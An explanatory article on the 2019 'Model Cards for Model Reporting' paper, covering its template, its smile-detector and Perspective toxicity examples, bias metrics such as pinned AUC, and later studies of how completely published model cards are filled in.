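# "Model Cards for Model Reporting" (2019): the paper, its examples and its reception

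## What did the paper propose, and why?

Instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, a machine-learning model learns from examples to do a task, such as telling whether a face in a photograph is smiling. Companies and researchers often release models for other developers to build into their own products. These developers may know very little about what the makers built a model for, how they tested it, or which people it fails on. A model card is a short document in which the makers give this information when they release the model.

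*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) proposed that every released model should come with a one- or two-page record of its purpose, limits and measured performance, with separate figures for different groups of people. A first version appeared online in October 2018, and the paper was presented in Atlanta in January 2019 at FAT*, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Eight of the nine authors gave Google addresses: Margaret Mitchell, Simone Wu, Andrew Zaldivar, Parker Barnes, Lucy Vasserman, Ben Hutchinson, Elena Spitzer and Timnit Gebru. The ninth, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, gave one at the University of Toronto. The paper now has more than 2,000 citations, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face has adopted the format, according to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025).

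Mitchell had led Google's Ethical AI team since it began in 2017, and Gebru joined as co-lead in September 2018 (Bloomberg, *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*). Gebru left in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models (she says Google fired her, but Google says she resigned), and in February 2021 Google fired Mitchell too, alleging that she had broken its conduct and security rules (Kahn, 2021, *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*; Axios, 2021, *Google fires another AI ethics leader*).

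### Why models needed documentation

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* starts from the problem that systematic errors in commercial systems were being found only after release, once the people affected had spoken up. By 2018 researchers had found such errors in face detection, criminal justice and the scoring of toxic comments. The paper's main example is Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, who found that commercial face recognition software could not detect her face. She later tested such systems with other researchers, including Gebru. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) summarises one result, that three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but had error rates as high as 33% on darker-skinned women. The documentation released with models, where there was any, gave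 buyers very little information.

The paper compares model cards to reporting and testing practices in other industries. Makers of electronic components publish a datasheet with each part, giving its performance under different test conditions. Machine learning had no standard tests of that sort and no standard way to report the results. Two more analogies concern people left out of testing. Car-safety testers introduced crash dummies with typically female bodies only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in real side impacts. Drug developers ran trials on men alone, which led to overdosing in women. According to the paper, the US Food and Drug Administration required companies in 1998 to break down trial results by groups such as age, race and gender. That rule is the closest match to a model card because it concerned reporting, although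 it was mandatory and the paper proposed that model cards be voluntary.

This kind of reporting, called disaggregated evaluation, gives a model's performance separately for each group or condition instead of as one overall figure. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 faces, 100 of them belonging to darker-skinned women, and a program gets 33 of those 100 wrong along with 9 of the other 900. Its overall error rate of 4.2% hides the difference between a 33% error rate for darker-skinned women and a 1% rate for everyone else. A group's errors affect the overall rate less when the group makes up a smaller share of the test set.

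### The General Motors case

Splitting the results by one characteristic at a time can still miss problems that affect people with a particular combination of characteristics. As an example, Mitchell and colleagues cite a lawsuit discussed by Kimberlé Crenshaw, the legal scholar who coined the term "intersectionality" for the way race and sex discrimination combine. In their account, Emma DeGraffenreid sued General Motors in 1976 for discriminating against Black women in hiring. The judges answered that the company hired many women, as secretaries, and many Black people, in the factory, so it could not have discriminated against Black women. But the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men, so Black women had no chance of a job there.

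According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit's opinion in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), General Motors did hire DeGraffenreid, in June 1973, and laid her off the following January. She and four other Black women were suing mainly over the layoffs, which followed seniority, with the most recently hired workers losing their jobs first. Before 1970 the St. Louis plant had employed one Black woman, a janitor. It had also employed some women to make seats and upholstery, but none of them were Black. By late 1973 it had 155 Black women among about 8,500 workers, most of them hired that year, and the layoffs of January 1974 included every Black woman in production.

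The trial court held that the women could sue for race discrimination or for sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". It threw out the sex claim partly because General Motors had been hiring women since before the law against job discrimination took effect. The appeal judges did not fully accept this reasoning, though they upheld part of the outcome on other grounds. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, Crenshaw (1989) concluded that courts were protecting Black women only as far as their experience matched that of white women or of Black men. The model card paper cites this 1989 article, which describes a dispute over layoffs, but the version with the secretaries and the factory floor is closer to the one in Crenshaw's 2015 newspaper piece, *Why intersectionality can't wait*.

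The real figures don't weaken the statistical point, and arguably strengthen it. The plant employed some women before 1970, but only one Black woman, a janitor. Similarly, a model's error rate may be tolerable for women and for Black people but terrible for Black women, if they are a small part of both groups. The paper therefore proposes reporting both unitary results, for one factor at a time, and intersectional results, for combinations of factors.

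Reporting a model's performance separately for each demographic group requires test data with labels for race or gender. The authors say it is not always clear how to assign such labels, or whether a dataset should have them at all. They advise using labels that people chose for themselves, or else clearly marking the labels as somebody's perception. If neither is possible, they suggest using datasets of public figures whose identities are public knowledge.

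### Other proposals of 2018

Several groups were proposing ways to document machine learning data and models that year. Gebru and colleagues had already proposed datasheets, in which a dataset's creators explain why and how they collected it, what it contains and what others should use it for. Mitchell's group, which Gebru had by then joined, proposed model cards as a companion to datasheets. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (2018) outlined a standard display of a dataset's "ingredients", some of them computed by statistical software, and Bender and Friedman proposed a similar scheme for language data in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018).

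*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), written at IBM, proposed documentation for a finished AI service, which is larger than a dataset or a model. Customers reach such a service over the internet, and it may contain many models. Mitchell's group wrongly lists FactSheets among the documents that describe datasets. FactSheets were the nearest rival to model cards, and their designers thought harder about who should check the answers.

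### The nine sections of the template

The template has nine sections. The authors do not treat them as exhaustive, and developers may adapt them to the model and its readers.

A model card opens with model details: who built the model, when, which version it is, what type of model it is, how it was trained, and where to send questions. The developer's name lets readers look for conflicts of interest, the date helps them judge which techniques and data were probably available, and the version number lets them match a known bug to the right release. The authors say that nobody has to reveal proprietary training techniques in this section.

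Under intended use, the developer names the tasks and users the model is for, then lists out-of-scope uses, which the model was not built for and should not be put to. Warning labels on food and toys inspired the out-of-scope list. One of the paper's sample warnings is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one). Developers should also consider what other technology users might mistake the model for, and point to a better-suited model if they know of one.

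Factors come next, and they are the most distinctive part of the design. A factor is anything across which performance may vary, and the paper has three sorts in mind:

- groups of people, who may differ by age, gender or skin type;
- instruments, such as the camera and lens that took a picture;
- environments, such as poor light or humid air, both of which make face detection less accurate.

The developer has to list both the relevant factors, which could foreseeably affect performance, and the evaluation factors, for which the card reports results. If the lists differ, the developer explains why. The paper's example is the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types by its reaction to sun. Skin type matters for face detection, but a developer may have no test set with skin-type labels. Using two lists is clever because readers can see which tests are missing, though this depends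 on the developer listing the untested factor as relevant in the first place.

The metrics section covers which performance measures the developer chose and why. For a model that answers yes or no, the paper recommends reporting four error rates. The false positive rate is the share of true noes that the model marks as yes, and the false negative rate is the share of true yeses that it marks as no. The false discovery rate is the share of its yes answers that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the share of its no answers that are wrong. Which rate matters most depends on a person's role. Someone running a surveillance system may want few false negatives, while the people under surveillance would rather have few false positives. Some of the rates also correspond to formal definitions of fairness. A model satisfies "equality of opportunity" if its false negative rate is equal across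 groups, and "equality of odds" if its false positive rate is equal as well.

For models that produce a score, the metrics section should also give the threshold above which the score counts as a yes, and explain why the developer chose it. Raising the threshold generally reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and a digital card could include a slider for adjusting it. The section should also show how uncertain each figure is, for instance with confidence intervals. This matters more as the groups get narrower, because each extra split leaves fewer test cases in each group.

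"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes that developers name the test sets they used to evaluate a model, explain why they chose them and describe any preparation, such as cropping photographs. The test sets should include hard cases, and some should be public so that outsiders can use them. If a model is meant for a workplace where everyone is much alike, the paper suggests testing it once on people like the staff and again on people from outside, such as children and the elderly.

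"Model Cards for Model Reporting" says that a card should ideally describe the training data as fully as the evaluation data. But because training data may be proprietary or under a non-disclosure agreement, the paper accepts basic details, such as how the data is distributed across groups, along with anything else that might indicate biases the model has learned. This concession is understandable in a paper written mostly by people at a large company, but it means a developer can follow the template and still leave outsiders unable to check where a bias came from.

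The quantitative analyses section reports the chosen metrics for the chosen factors, first one at a time and then in combination, with error bars. The ethical considerations section is less structured. It covers whether the model uses sensitive data, whether it could affect decisions about health or safety, what the developers did to reduce the risks, and who might be harmed, how badly and how probably. If the developers cannot tell, they should write that they considered the question and that the answer is unknown. The caveats and recommendations section covers any remaining concerns, including groups missing from the test set, further tests needed in light of the results, and what an ideal test set would look like.

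Model cards are meant for a wide range of readers. Model developers could compare their work with that of others, and software developers could design a product around a model's known errors. Organisations could decide whether to adopt a model, and policymakers could learn how such systems fail. People affected by a model without having agreed to its use might consult the card to understand what happened to them or to "pursue remedies". That is a lot to expect of two pages, since an engineer choosing a threshold and a person turned down by an algorithm need quite different things. The paper leaves it to future work to study how different readers use a card.

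### Why would a developer fill one in honestly?

One reason for proposing model cards was that filling them in could itself do some good. A team that has to report results by group must first run the tests, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that routine cards might have led the makers of one toxicity detector to find some of its biases sooner. Gebru and colleagues considered the reflection involved in filling in a datasheet central to its purpose, so they did not want the process automated. Arnold and colleagues at IBM, by contrast, looked forward to automating almost the whole FactSheet.

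Cards can prompt reflection only if a team is willing to reflect, though. The January 2019 version of the paper added an argument that was not in the October 2018 preprint. It suggested that developers may have a further incentive to publish cards, because cards help prospective users work out which model suits their purpose. In a market, informed users would favour the well-documented model and so reward its developer.

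Arnold and colleagues had made much the same case at greater length. They expected suppliers who published FactSheets to win customers' trust, and peer pressure to lead other suppliers to publish them too, as with the Energy Star label for efficient appliances. Without FactSheets, they feared what economists call a "market for lemons", where buyers cannot tell good products from bad, so the bad ones drive out the good.

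There are at least three problems with this. First, a developer who reports a 33% error rate for one group may lose business to a rival who reports nothing, so disclosure benefits the developer only once buyers treat silence as a bad sign. Second, the buyer is often not the person harmed by the errors. In the paper's surveillance example, the customer would reward a low false negative rate, while the people on camera, who want a low false positive rate, are not buying the system. Third, users are well informed only if the card is truthful.

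"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledges that the usefulness and accuracy of a card "relies on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself". It says that cards are unlikely, at least in the near term, to be standardised tightly enough to prevent misleading ones, whether or not the developer means to mislead. This badly weakens the market argument, though it doesn't defeat it, because if buyers cannot tell an honest card from a flattering one, the lemons problem applies to the cards instead of the models.

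Arnold and colleagues also worried that suppliers might choose test conditions that flatter them. They wanted a precise common standard to set the metrics and conditions instead. Customers could then repeat the tests themselves, avoiding what Arnold's group called the "onerous requirement of third-party testing". The group expected outside certification mainly for the highest-stakes uses, regulated business and the public sector. Mitchell's group had less faith in standards and so relied more on outside checks. They called the model card "one transparency tool among many" and wanted it used alongside third-party audits, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) by experts and non-experts, and better ways for users to report problems.

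"Model Cards for Model Reporting" does not say who would pay the auditors or give them access. The public test sets would help, since an outsider with access to the model could use them to check the developer's figures. But a developer can follow the template fully and still keep the training data private, and the template does not require companies to give auditors access.

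## What do the paper's two example cards show?

Mitchell and colleagues filled in the template for two models. One detects smiles in photographs, and the other scores online comments for toxicity. Each card is about a page long.

### The smile detector

Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto built the smile detector in 2018. They retrained a face-recognition neural network to decide whether the person in a photograph is smiling. The photographs came from CelebA, a public dataset of 202,599 pictures of 10,177 people, most of them celebrities. Annotators had labelled each picture for 40 attributes, including "Smiling", "Male" and "Young", going by how the person looked. The researchers trained the model on one part of CelebA and tested it on another.

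The card lists three intended uses: adding cartoon smiles to photographs and other fun applications, describing pictures to blind people, and finding smiling photographs automatically. It rules out detecting emotions, because the annotators labelled how a face looked, not what the person felt. The warning is useful because a shop or an employer might easily mistake a smile detector for a happiness detector.

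The model gives each face a score, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as a smile. The card reports four error rates at that threshold, by gender, by age and by both together, with 95% confidence intervals from bootstrap resampling. Bootstrap resampling means drawing many new test sets at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and measuring how much the error rates vary between them.

The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for the other groups, and the false negative rate was higher for men as a whole than for women. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model might not suit a diverse audience, and suggested training it further on pictures of older men. They thought it would be most useful where finding smiles matters more than finding their absence, as in an app that picks out "fun moments".

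### The four error rates

All four rates come from the same four counts. True positives (TP) are smiling faces that the model marked as smiling, and false negatives (FN) are smiling faces that it missed. True negatives (TN) are unsmiling faces that it marked as not smiling, and false positives (FP) are unsmiling faces that it marked as smiling. The standard definitions are:

- false positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN)
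- false negative rate (FNR) = FN / (FN + TP)
- false discovery rate (FDR) = FP / (FP + TP)
- false omission rate (FOR) = FN / (FN + TN)

The card defines the last two incoherently. It describes the false discovery rate as the fraction of negative predictions that are "incorrectly predicted to be positive", but a negative prediction cannot also be a positive one.

The false discovery rate depends on how many people in the group are smiling, as well as on how well the model works. Here is an invented example with two groups of 1,000 faces:

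| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling faces | 500 | 200 |
| Unsmiling faces | 500 | 800 |
| True positives | 450 | 180 |
| False negatives | 50 | 20 |
| False positives | 25 | 40 |
| True negatives | 475 | 760 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% |
| False discovery rate | 25/475 = 5.3% | 40/220 = 18.2% |
| False omission rate | 50/525 = 9.5% | 20/780 = 2.6% |

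The model is as accurate on smiling faces in group A as in group B, and the same is true for unsmiling faces. But group B has more unsmiling faces that the model can mistake for smiling ones, and fewer smiling faces that it can identify correctly, so its false discovery rate is more than three times as high. Someone who saw only that rate would think the model was worse for group B, while someone who saw only the false omission rate would think it was worse for group A. This is a good reason to list all four error rates, as the paper recommends.

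The general relation appears in a paper on tools that predict reoffending, by Chouldechova (2017), *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. If p is the share of a group that is really positive (here, smiling), her equation can be rearranged as:

FDR / (1 − FDR) = [(1 − p) / p] × [FPR / (1 − FNR)]

The first bracket depends only on the group, and the second only on the model's error rates for that group. So if p differs between two groups, an imperfect model with the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate for both groups must have different false discovery rates for them.

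This matters because different definitions of fairness require different rates to be equal. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equality of opportunity and equality of odds, which concern false negative and false positive rates. A third definition, predictive parity, requires equal false discovery rates. Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Both were correct about the numbers, but because 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, COMPAS could not have met both standards.

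### Is the gap for older men a fault in the model?

A later smile detector shows how much the share of smiles can matter. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues trained it on CelebA and also used a threshold of 0.5 in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019). Four of the five authors had worked on the model card paper. The detector had a lower false positive rate for men than for women (11.9% against 16.5%) but a higher false negative rate (11.2% against 5.0%).

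They did not report false discovery rates, but these can be calculated from the test-set counts in *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition* (2020). About 40% of the men in CelebA's test pictures are smiling, compared with 56% of the women, which gives false discovery rates of about 16.7% for men and 11.9% for women. So the detector was less likely to label an unsmiling man as smiling than an unsmiling woman, but its "smiling" labels were wrong more often for men. If 56% of the men had been smiling too, with the same error rates, the men's false discovery rate would have been about 9.5%, lower than the women's.

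The gap for older men in the original card could arise because they smile less in the photographs, because the model is weaker on them, or both. The card's text does not give each group's share of smiles, and the published counts split the test pictures by gender and by age but not by both together. If the cause is that older men smile less, training on more pictures of them would not close the gap unless the model became better at older men than at everyone else. The errors affect users of the photo app whatever the cause. The higher false negative rate for men is better evidence of a fault, because it is calculated only from pictures of smiling men and so does not depend on how many men smile.

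Even then, a model card cannot show which feature of a face causes the errors, because comparing groups of real photographs does not separate one feature from another. Denton and colleagues tried to find out by generating artificial faces and changing one characteristic at a time, such as age or makeup. Some changes flipped the detector's answer although the mouth looked nearly identical. The method was imperfect, since adding makeup often changed the hair too.

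### The toxicity classifier

The second card covers a model behind Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017. A website submits a comment and receives a score between 0 and 1 for how likely readers are to see it as toxic. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to make people leave a discussion. The card lists supporting human moderators and giving feedback to people writing comments as intended uses. It lists fully automated moderation and judgments about specific individuals as uses to avoid.

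This card groups comments by the identity words they contain, such as "gay" or "black". Jigsaw's researchers did this because information about who wrote or read a comment is often unavailable. The results therefore show whether the model is worse at scoring comments *about* gay people, but not whether it is worse at scoring comments *by* gay people, which a moderator might care about just as much.

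The test sentences follow a method from *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017). Dixon, Li and colleagues wrote template sentences, some harmless ("I am a ... person, ask me anything") and some toxic ("I hate all ..."), and put about 50 identity terms into each. This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Because every term appears in the same sentences, any difference in scores between terms must come from the terms themselves. Mitchell and colleagues used an intersectional version of this test set.

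Version 1 of the classifier did badly on several terms, especially "gay", "lesbian" and "homosexual", and some users noticed the problem. By version 5, its performance was much more even across terms.

Dixon and colleagues had traced this kind of bias to the training data. In their set of 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, so their model learned to treat the word as a sign of toxicity. They added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected terms. This made the scores more even across terms and left overall performance almost unchanged. Adding the same number of random passages did not help, so the improvement came from the choice of passages and not just from more data. Jigsaw used the same technique on later versions of Perspective.

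### How pinned AUC works

The toxicity card reports a measure called pinned AUC for each term. Ordinary AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and a model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5. AUC doesn't require a threshold, so it suits a service whose customers choose their own.

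Calculating AUC separately for each group can miss a serious bias, though. Suppose a model adds a large amount to the toxicity score of every comment containing the word "short". Toxic comments with that word still score higher than harmless ones with it, so the AUC within the group looks fine. But the harmless ones may now score higher than toxic comments without the word, and a moderator who uses one threshold for all comments will remove them. When Dixon and colleagues simulated this, the AUC was 0.93 within each of three groups and didn't reveal the bias.

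To calculate pinned AUC for a term, a researcher takes the comments containing the term, adds a random sample of equal size from the whole test set, and calculates the AUC of the mixture. In the simulation, pinned AUC revealed the bias, with a value of 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two groups.

### The flaw in pinned AUC

On 5 March 2019, about five weeks after the conference in Atlanta, six Jigsaw researchers published a critique of pinned AUC, *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). The six included Lucy Vasserman, an author of the model card paper, and several of the people who had invented the measure. They took the 1,514 test sentences containing "gay", randomly removed half of the harmless ones, and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. Version 1's pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, so changing the test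 data had made the same model look less biased.

The reason is that pinned AUC is a weighted average of four ordinary AUCs. Each one compares a set of harmless comments with a set of toxic ones:

- harmless and toxic comments from the general sample;
- harmless and toxic comments from the group;
- harmless comments from the general sample and toxic ones from the group;
- harmless comments from the group and toxic ones from the general sample.

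Each comparison is weighted by its share of all the pairs of comments, which is a quarter when every group is half toxic. The bias against "gay" appears mainly in the last comparison, because harmless sentences with the word were scoring as high as ordinary toxic ones. Removing half of those harmless sentences cuts that comparison's weight from 25% to about 17% and raises the weight of the third comparison, where version 1 made almost no mistakes, from 25% to about 34%. The average therefore goes up although none of its four parts has improved.

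The toxicity card avoids this flaw because its test set had equal shares of toxic and harmless sentences for every term. Real comments are rarely so balanced. In a set of 1.8 million that Jigsaw collected, raters found 8% of all comments toxic but 28% of those that mentioned homosexuality. A developer who applied the card's method to real data could therefore get misleading results.

Five of the six critics proposed replacements the same year in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), which recommended reporting five numbers instead of one. Three are the last three comparisons in the list above, reported separately. Subgroup AUC uses only comments about the group. BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless general comments with toxic ones about the group, and a low value suggests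 the model will miss toxic comments about the group. BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic general comments with harmless ones about the group, and a low value suggests the model will flag harmless comments about the group as toxic. The other two, the Positive and Negative Average Equality Gaps, measure how far the scores of toxic and harmless comments about the group are shifted up or down. They run from −0.5 to 0.5, with 0 meaning no average shift.

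The new numbers make version 1 look much worse, even on the balanced test set:

| Term | Pinned AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 1 | Pinned AUC, version 6 | BPSN AUC, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| homosexual | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| lesbian | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The BPSN AUC of 0.43 means that a harmless sentence with the word "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic sentence about someone else more often than not. The pinned AUC still looks respectable at 0.85 because it averages this failure with three comparisons that went well. The card's balanced data protected it from the distortion, but its readers would still have underestimated the problem.

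Version 6 was clearly better but still biased. Real comments revealed more bias than the artificial sentences did. The improvement appeared mostly in comments under 100 characters, which the fix had targeted, and was much smaller across comments of all lengths.

### Where the examples fall short of the template

The smile card lists race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as factors that could affect performance, but it has results only for gender and age. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledges this and explains that no public smile dataset had the other labels. The template is meant to prompt this kind of disclosure. Still, errors on darker-skinned women were the paper's main reason for proposing model cards, and its own face-analysis example could not test for them. The card also recommends the model particularly for younger audiences, although its only age groups are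 "young" and "old" celebrities, with no separate results for children.

The entry on training data is thin in both cards. The smile detector's card only names the CelebA training split, although the data is public and the authors could have counted the men, women and smiles in it. The toxicity classifier's training data is proprietary. Its card names some sources, such as Wikipedia and the New York Times, and says that crowd workers supplied the labels, but it omits how often each identity term appeared in toxic and harmless comments. The template calls for this kind of basic detail when data is private. The omission is unfortunate because Dixon and colleagues had already shown that such counts could explain the bias.

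The smile card's ethics section is two sentences long and says only that the faces belong to public figures and that no new information was inferred or annotated. It doesn't cover who might be harmed, how badly or how probably, although a company could misuse a smile detector to monitor its staff. The toxicity card does slightly better. It lists Jigsaw's five guiding values and explains that, to protect privacy, the model doesn't use a user's history. But it doesn't discuss what happens to people whose harmless comments get high scores, which is the problem shown in its charts.

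### Perspective API after the paper

Perspective became important well beyond the paper, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Many researchers used it to measure online abuse, and AI developers used it to filter training text for language models and to grade the models' output.

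Mitchell and colleagues had cited the differences between versions 1 and 5 as a reason to update the card with every release. Jigsaw published model cards for Perspective and advice on thresholds, but it retrained the model without publicly logging the changes or letting users stay on an old version. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%, and the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark changed. A card describes one version of a model, so it has limited use for people who cannot tell which version they are using.

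Later studies also found biases that the 2019 card could not have revealed. Perspective too often flagged African-American English and slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed. It also gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10, while the English equivalent got 0.97. Hartmann and colleagues argue that outsiders could measure such gaps but not explain them, because Jigsaw had not documented who labelled the training comments. They also acknowledge that Perspective's faults are unusually well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that closed competitors may be no better.

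Jigsaw is closing Perspective on 31 December 2026 and will not help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone product of this kind. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text and asked Jigsaw to release the models and labelling guidelines. Unless Jigsaw releases them, outsiders will not be able to rerun the toxicity card's tests after the service closes.

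## Do published model cards contain what the paper asked for?

Google, Nvidia and Salesforce published cards for some of their own models. In 2020 Google also released the Model Card Toolkit, a free program that helps developers produce cards. Few outsiders used it. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found one project that used the toolkit and 23 others with a recognisable model card. They also looked for cards from large technology companies and startups, and found 28.

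The format spread much further through Hugging Face, which Mitchell later joined. Hugging Face shows each model's README (the file that introduces a project) under the label "Model Card". It advises developers on what to write but doesn't check the contents. A "model card" there may follow the 2019 template closely or be only a few dozen words long.

### The count in 2022

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined the 74,970 models on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 of them (42.8%) had a card, but these accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so the models people actually used mostly had some documentation. The researchers then searched the cards for keywords that indicate standard sections:

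| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models with cards |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers of popular models wrote fuller cards, but most of these cards still left out limitations. Training sections were becoming more common, while sections on limitations and evaluation were becoming rarer.

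Liang and colleagues also used software to sort the sentences in each section by topic. They found performance results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards, though this method may have missed figures in tables. Developers who reported results tended to give one average for the whole test set, without separate figures for each group. Warnings about misuse or unsuitable uses appeared in 8.1% of the sections on uses.

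### What the sections say

A heading shows only that the developer thought of the topic, so Bhat and colleagues read 132 documents: 50 cards for popular Hugging Face models, the 24 from GitHub, the 28 from companies, and, for comparison, 30 GitHub READMEs that didn't mention model cards. They turned the 2019 template into 22 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the card explains when not to use the model. Several raters tested the questions until they mostly agreed on the answers, and then one of them rated all the documents.

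Eighteen of the 22 kinds of information appeared in fewer than half of the documents. About a third (32%) named uses to avoid, and 35% discussed ethics or bias. Fewer than 10% explained how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem, or gave measurements to support their claims about ethics. The company and GitHub cards were generally more complete than those on Hugging Face, where only one card in the sample discussed ethics or bias. On average, the Hugging Face cards held about as much information as READMEs that never mentioned model cards.

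These figures overstate how much the cards contain, because even a vague sentence counted as a yes. In its ethics section, one company said only that it had tried to avoid bias by leaving demographic data out of the model. A model can work badly for one group even without such data, and the card reported no test for this. Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, which detects people, bags and faces in pictures, was much better. It warned that the model might fail on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, on objects more than 20% hidden, and in dark lighting. These are factors in the paper's sense, although they concern the picture rather than groups of people.

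More recent studies found similar gaps. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared ten cards with a list of 43 ethical requirements, drawn mainly from 26 AI ethics guidelines and three documentation schemes. They picked five at random from cards that earlier studies had praised, and five from the models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. All ten cards had information about data, training or results, and almost all gave intended uses. But descriptions of factors were scarce, and the cards contained almost nothing on fairness. Some warned that the model might be biased but didn't explain how anyone had looked for bias.

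Between them, the five praised cards met 13 of the 43 requirements and the five trending ones met 11. These counts are low partly because Mitchell and colleagues' template covers only 20 of the requirements. Ten cards are far too few to estimate how often cards on Hugging Face fail to meet a given requirement, but half of these came from a list of good examples, so the typical card is probably worse.

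In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) distinguished more directly between whether a card covers a topic and how well it does so. They rated 100 Hugging Face cards on 11 topics, marking each topic as detailed, only mentioned, or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs, usually in detail. Around 60% covered bias and fairness and 65% covered safety testing, but often superficially. These rates are much higher than those of 2022, but they are poor evidence of progress because the paper says little about how the 100 cards were chosen.

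The same cards used 947 different section names. Information about how to use the model appeared under 97 headings, evaluation under 52 and training under 38. Mitchell and colleagues deliberately let developers adapt the template, but the resulting variation makes it hard to compare two models side by side or to check thousands of cards automatically. Keyword searches like the one by Liang and colleagues probably miss some sections for this reason.

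The largest recent count, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), has a similar problem. It covered 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads, using a program that reads a model's files and card and produces an "AI bill of materials", a machine-readable inventory of things like the model's datasets, licence and known limitations. The program filled in the technical limitations field for 16.7% of the models and the safety risks field for 9.8%. Nearly every inventory had a description of the model, but only 211 of the descriptions (0.2%) were more than placeholder text.

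These figures measure what the program extracted, which may be less than a person would find. It recorded an intended use for none of the 97,940 models, although Puhlfürß and colleagues found one in almost every card they read. The program most likely missed this information, and it may have missed some limitations and safety risks too. Comparisons between models are more informative. The program found limitations for 49% of the models with both a cited research paper and named datasets, but for only 7% of those with neither. Another analysis, of 159,000 Hugging Face models, found information about bias for 18% of them, according to *When Models Meet Users* (2026).

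A complete card can still be wrong, and counting its sections won't reveal the errors. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research on reused models that found a significant gap between the performance developers claimed and the performance others got when they deployed the models.

### Do cards bring a model more users?

Liang and colleagues ran an experiment to test part of the paper's market argument, that users would favour well-documented models. They chose 42 fairly popular models that had no card, or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a detailed card for each. The cards took 40 minutes each to write on average and were about 600 words long.

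The team added 26 of the cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. For each model, they compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. They also followed 92 similar models that got no new card, to subtract any change that affected the whole site.

In the first and larger batch, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% rise among the comparison models. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly.

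Chance is a more likely explanation for the difference between the two batches than the Thanksgiving holiday, which Liang and colleagues suggested might have hidden an effect in the first. Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within the three weeks after both batches got their new cards, so it cannot easily explain why the results differ. With only 16 models in the second batch, one or two that happened to become popular could account for much of the average rise. Liang and colleagues called for larger, randomised studies.

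Even a reliable rise in downloads wouldn't show that cards make models safer to use. A good card should discourage some downloads, such as by a company that wants to use a smile detector to judge its employees' moods. The total also includes downloads by people who never read the warnings and by automated scripts. The experiment also couldn't test the most distinctive part of the proposal, which is evaluating a model on different groups of people. Forty minutes is enough to collect what is already known about a model, but hardly enough to do that evaluation.

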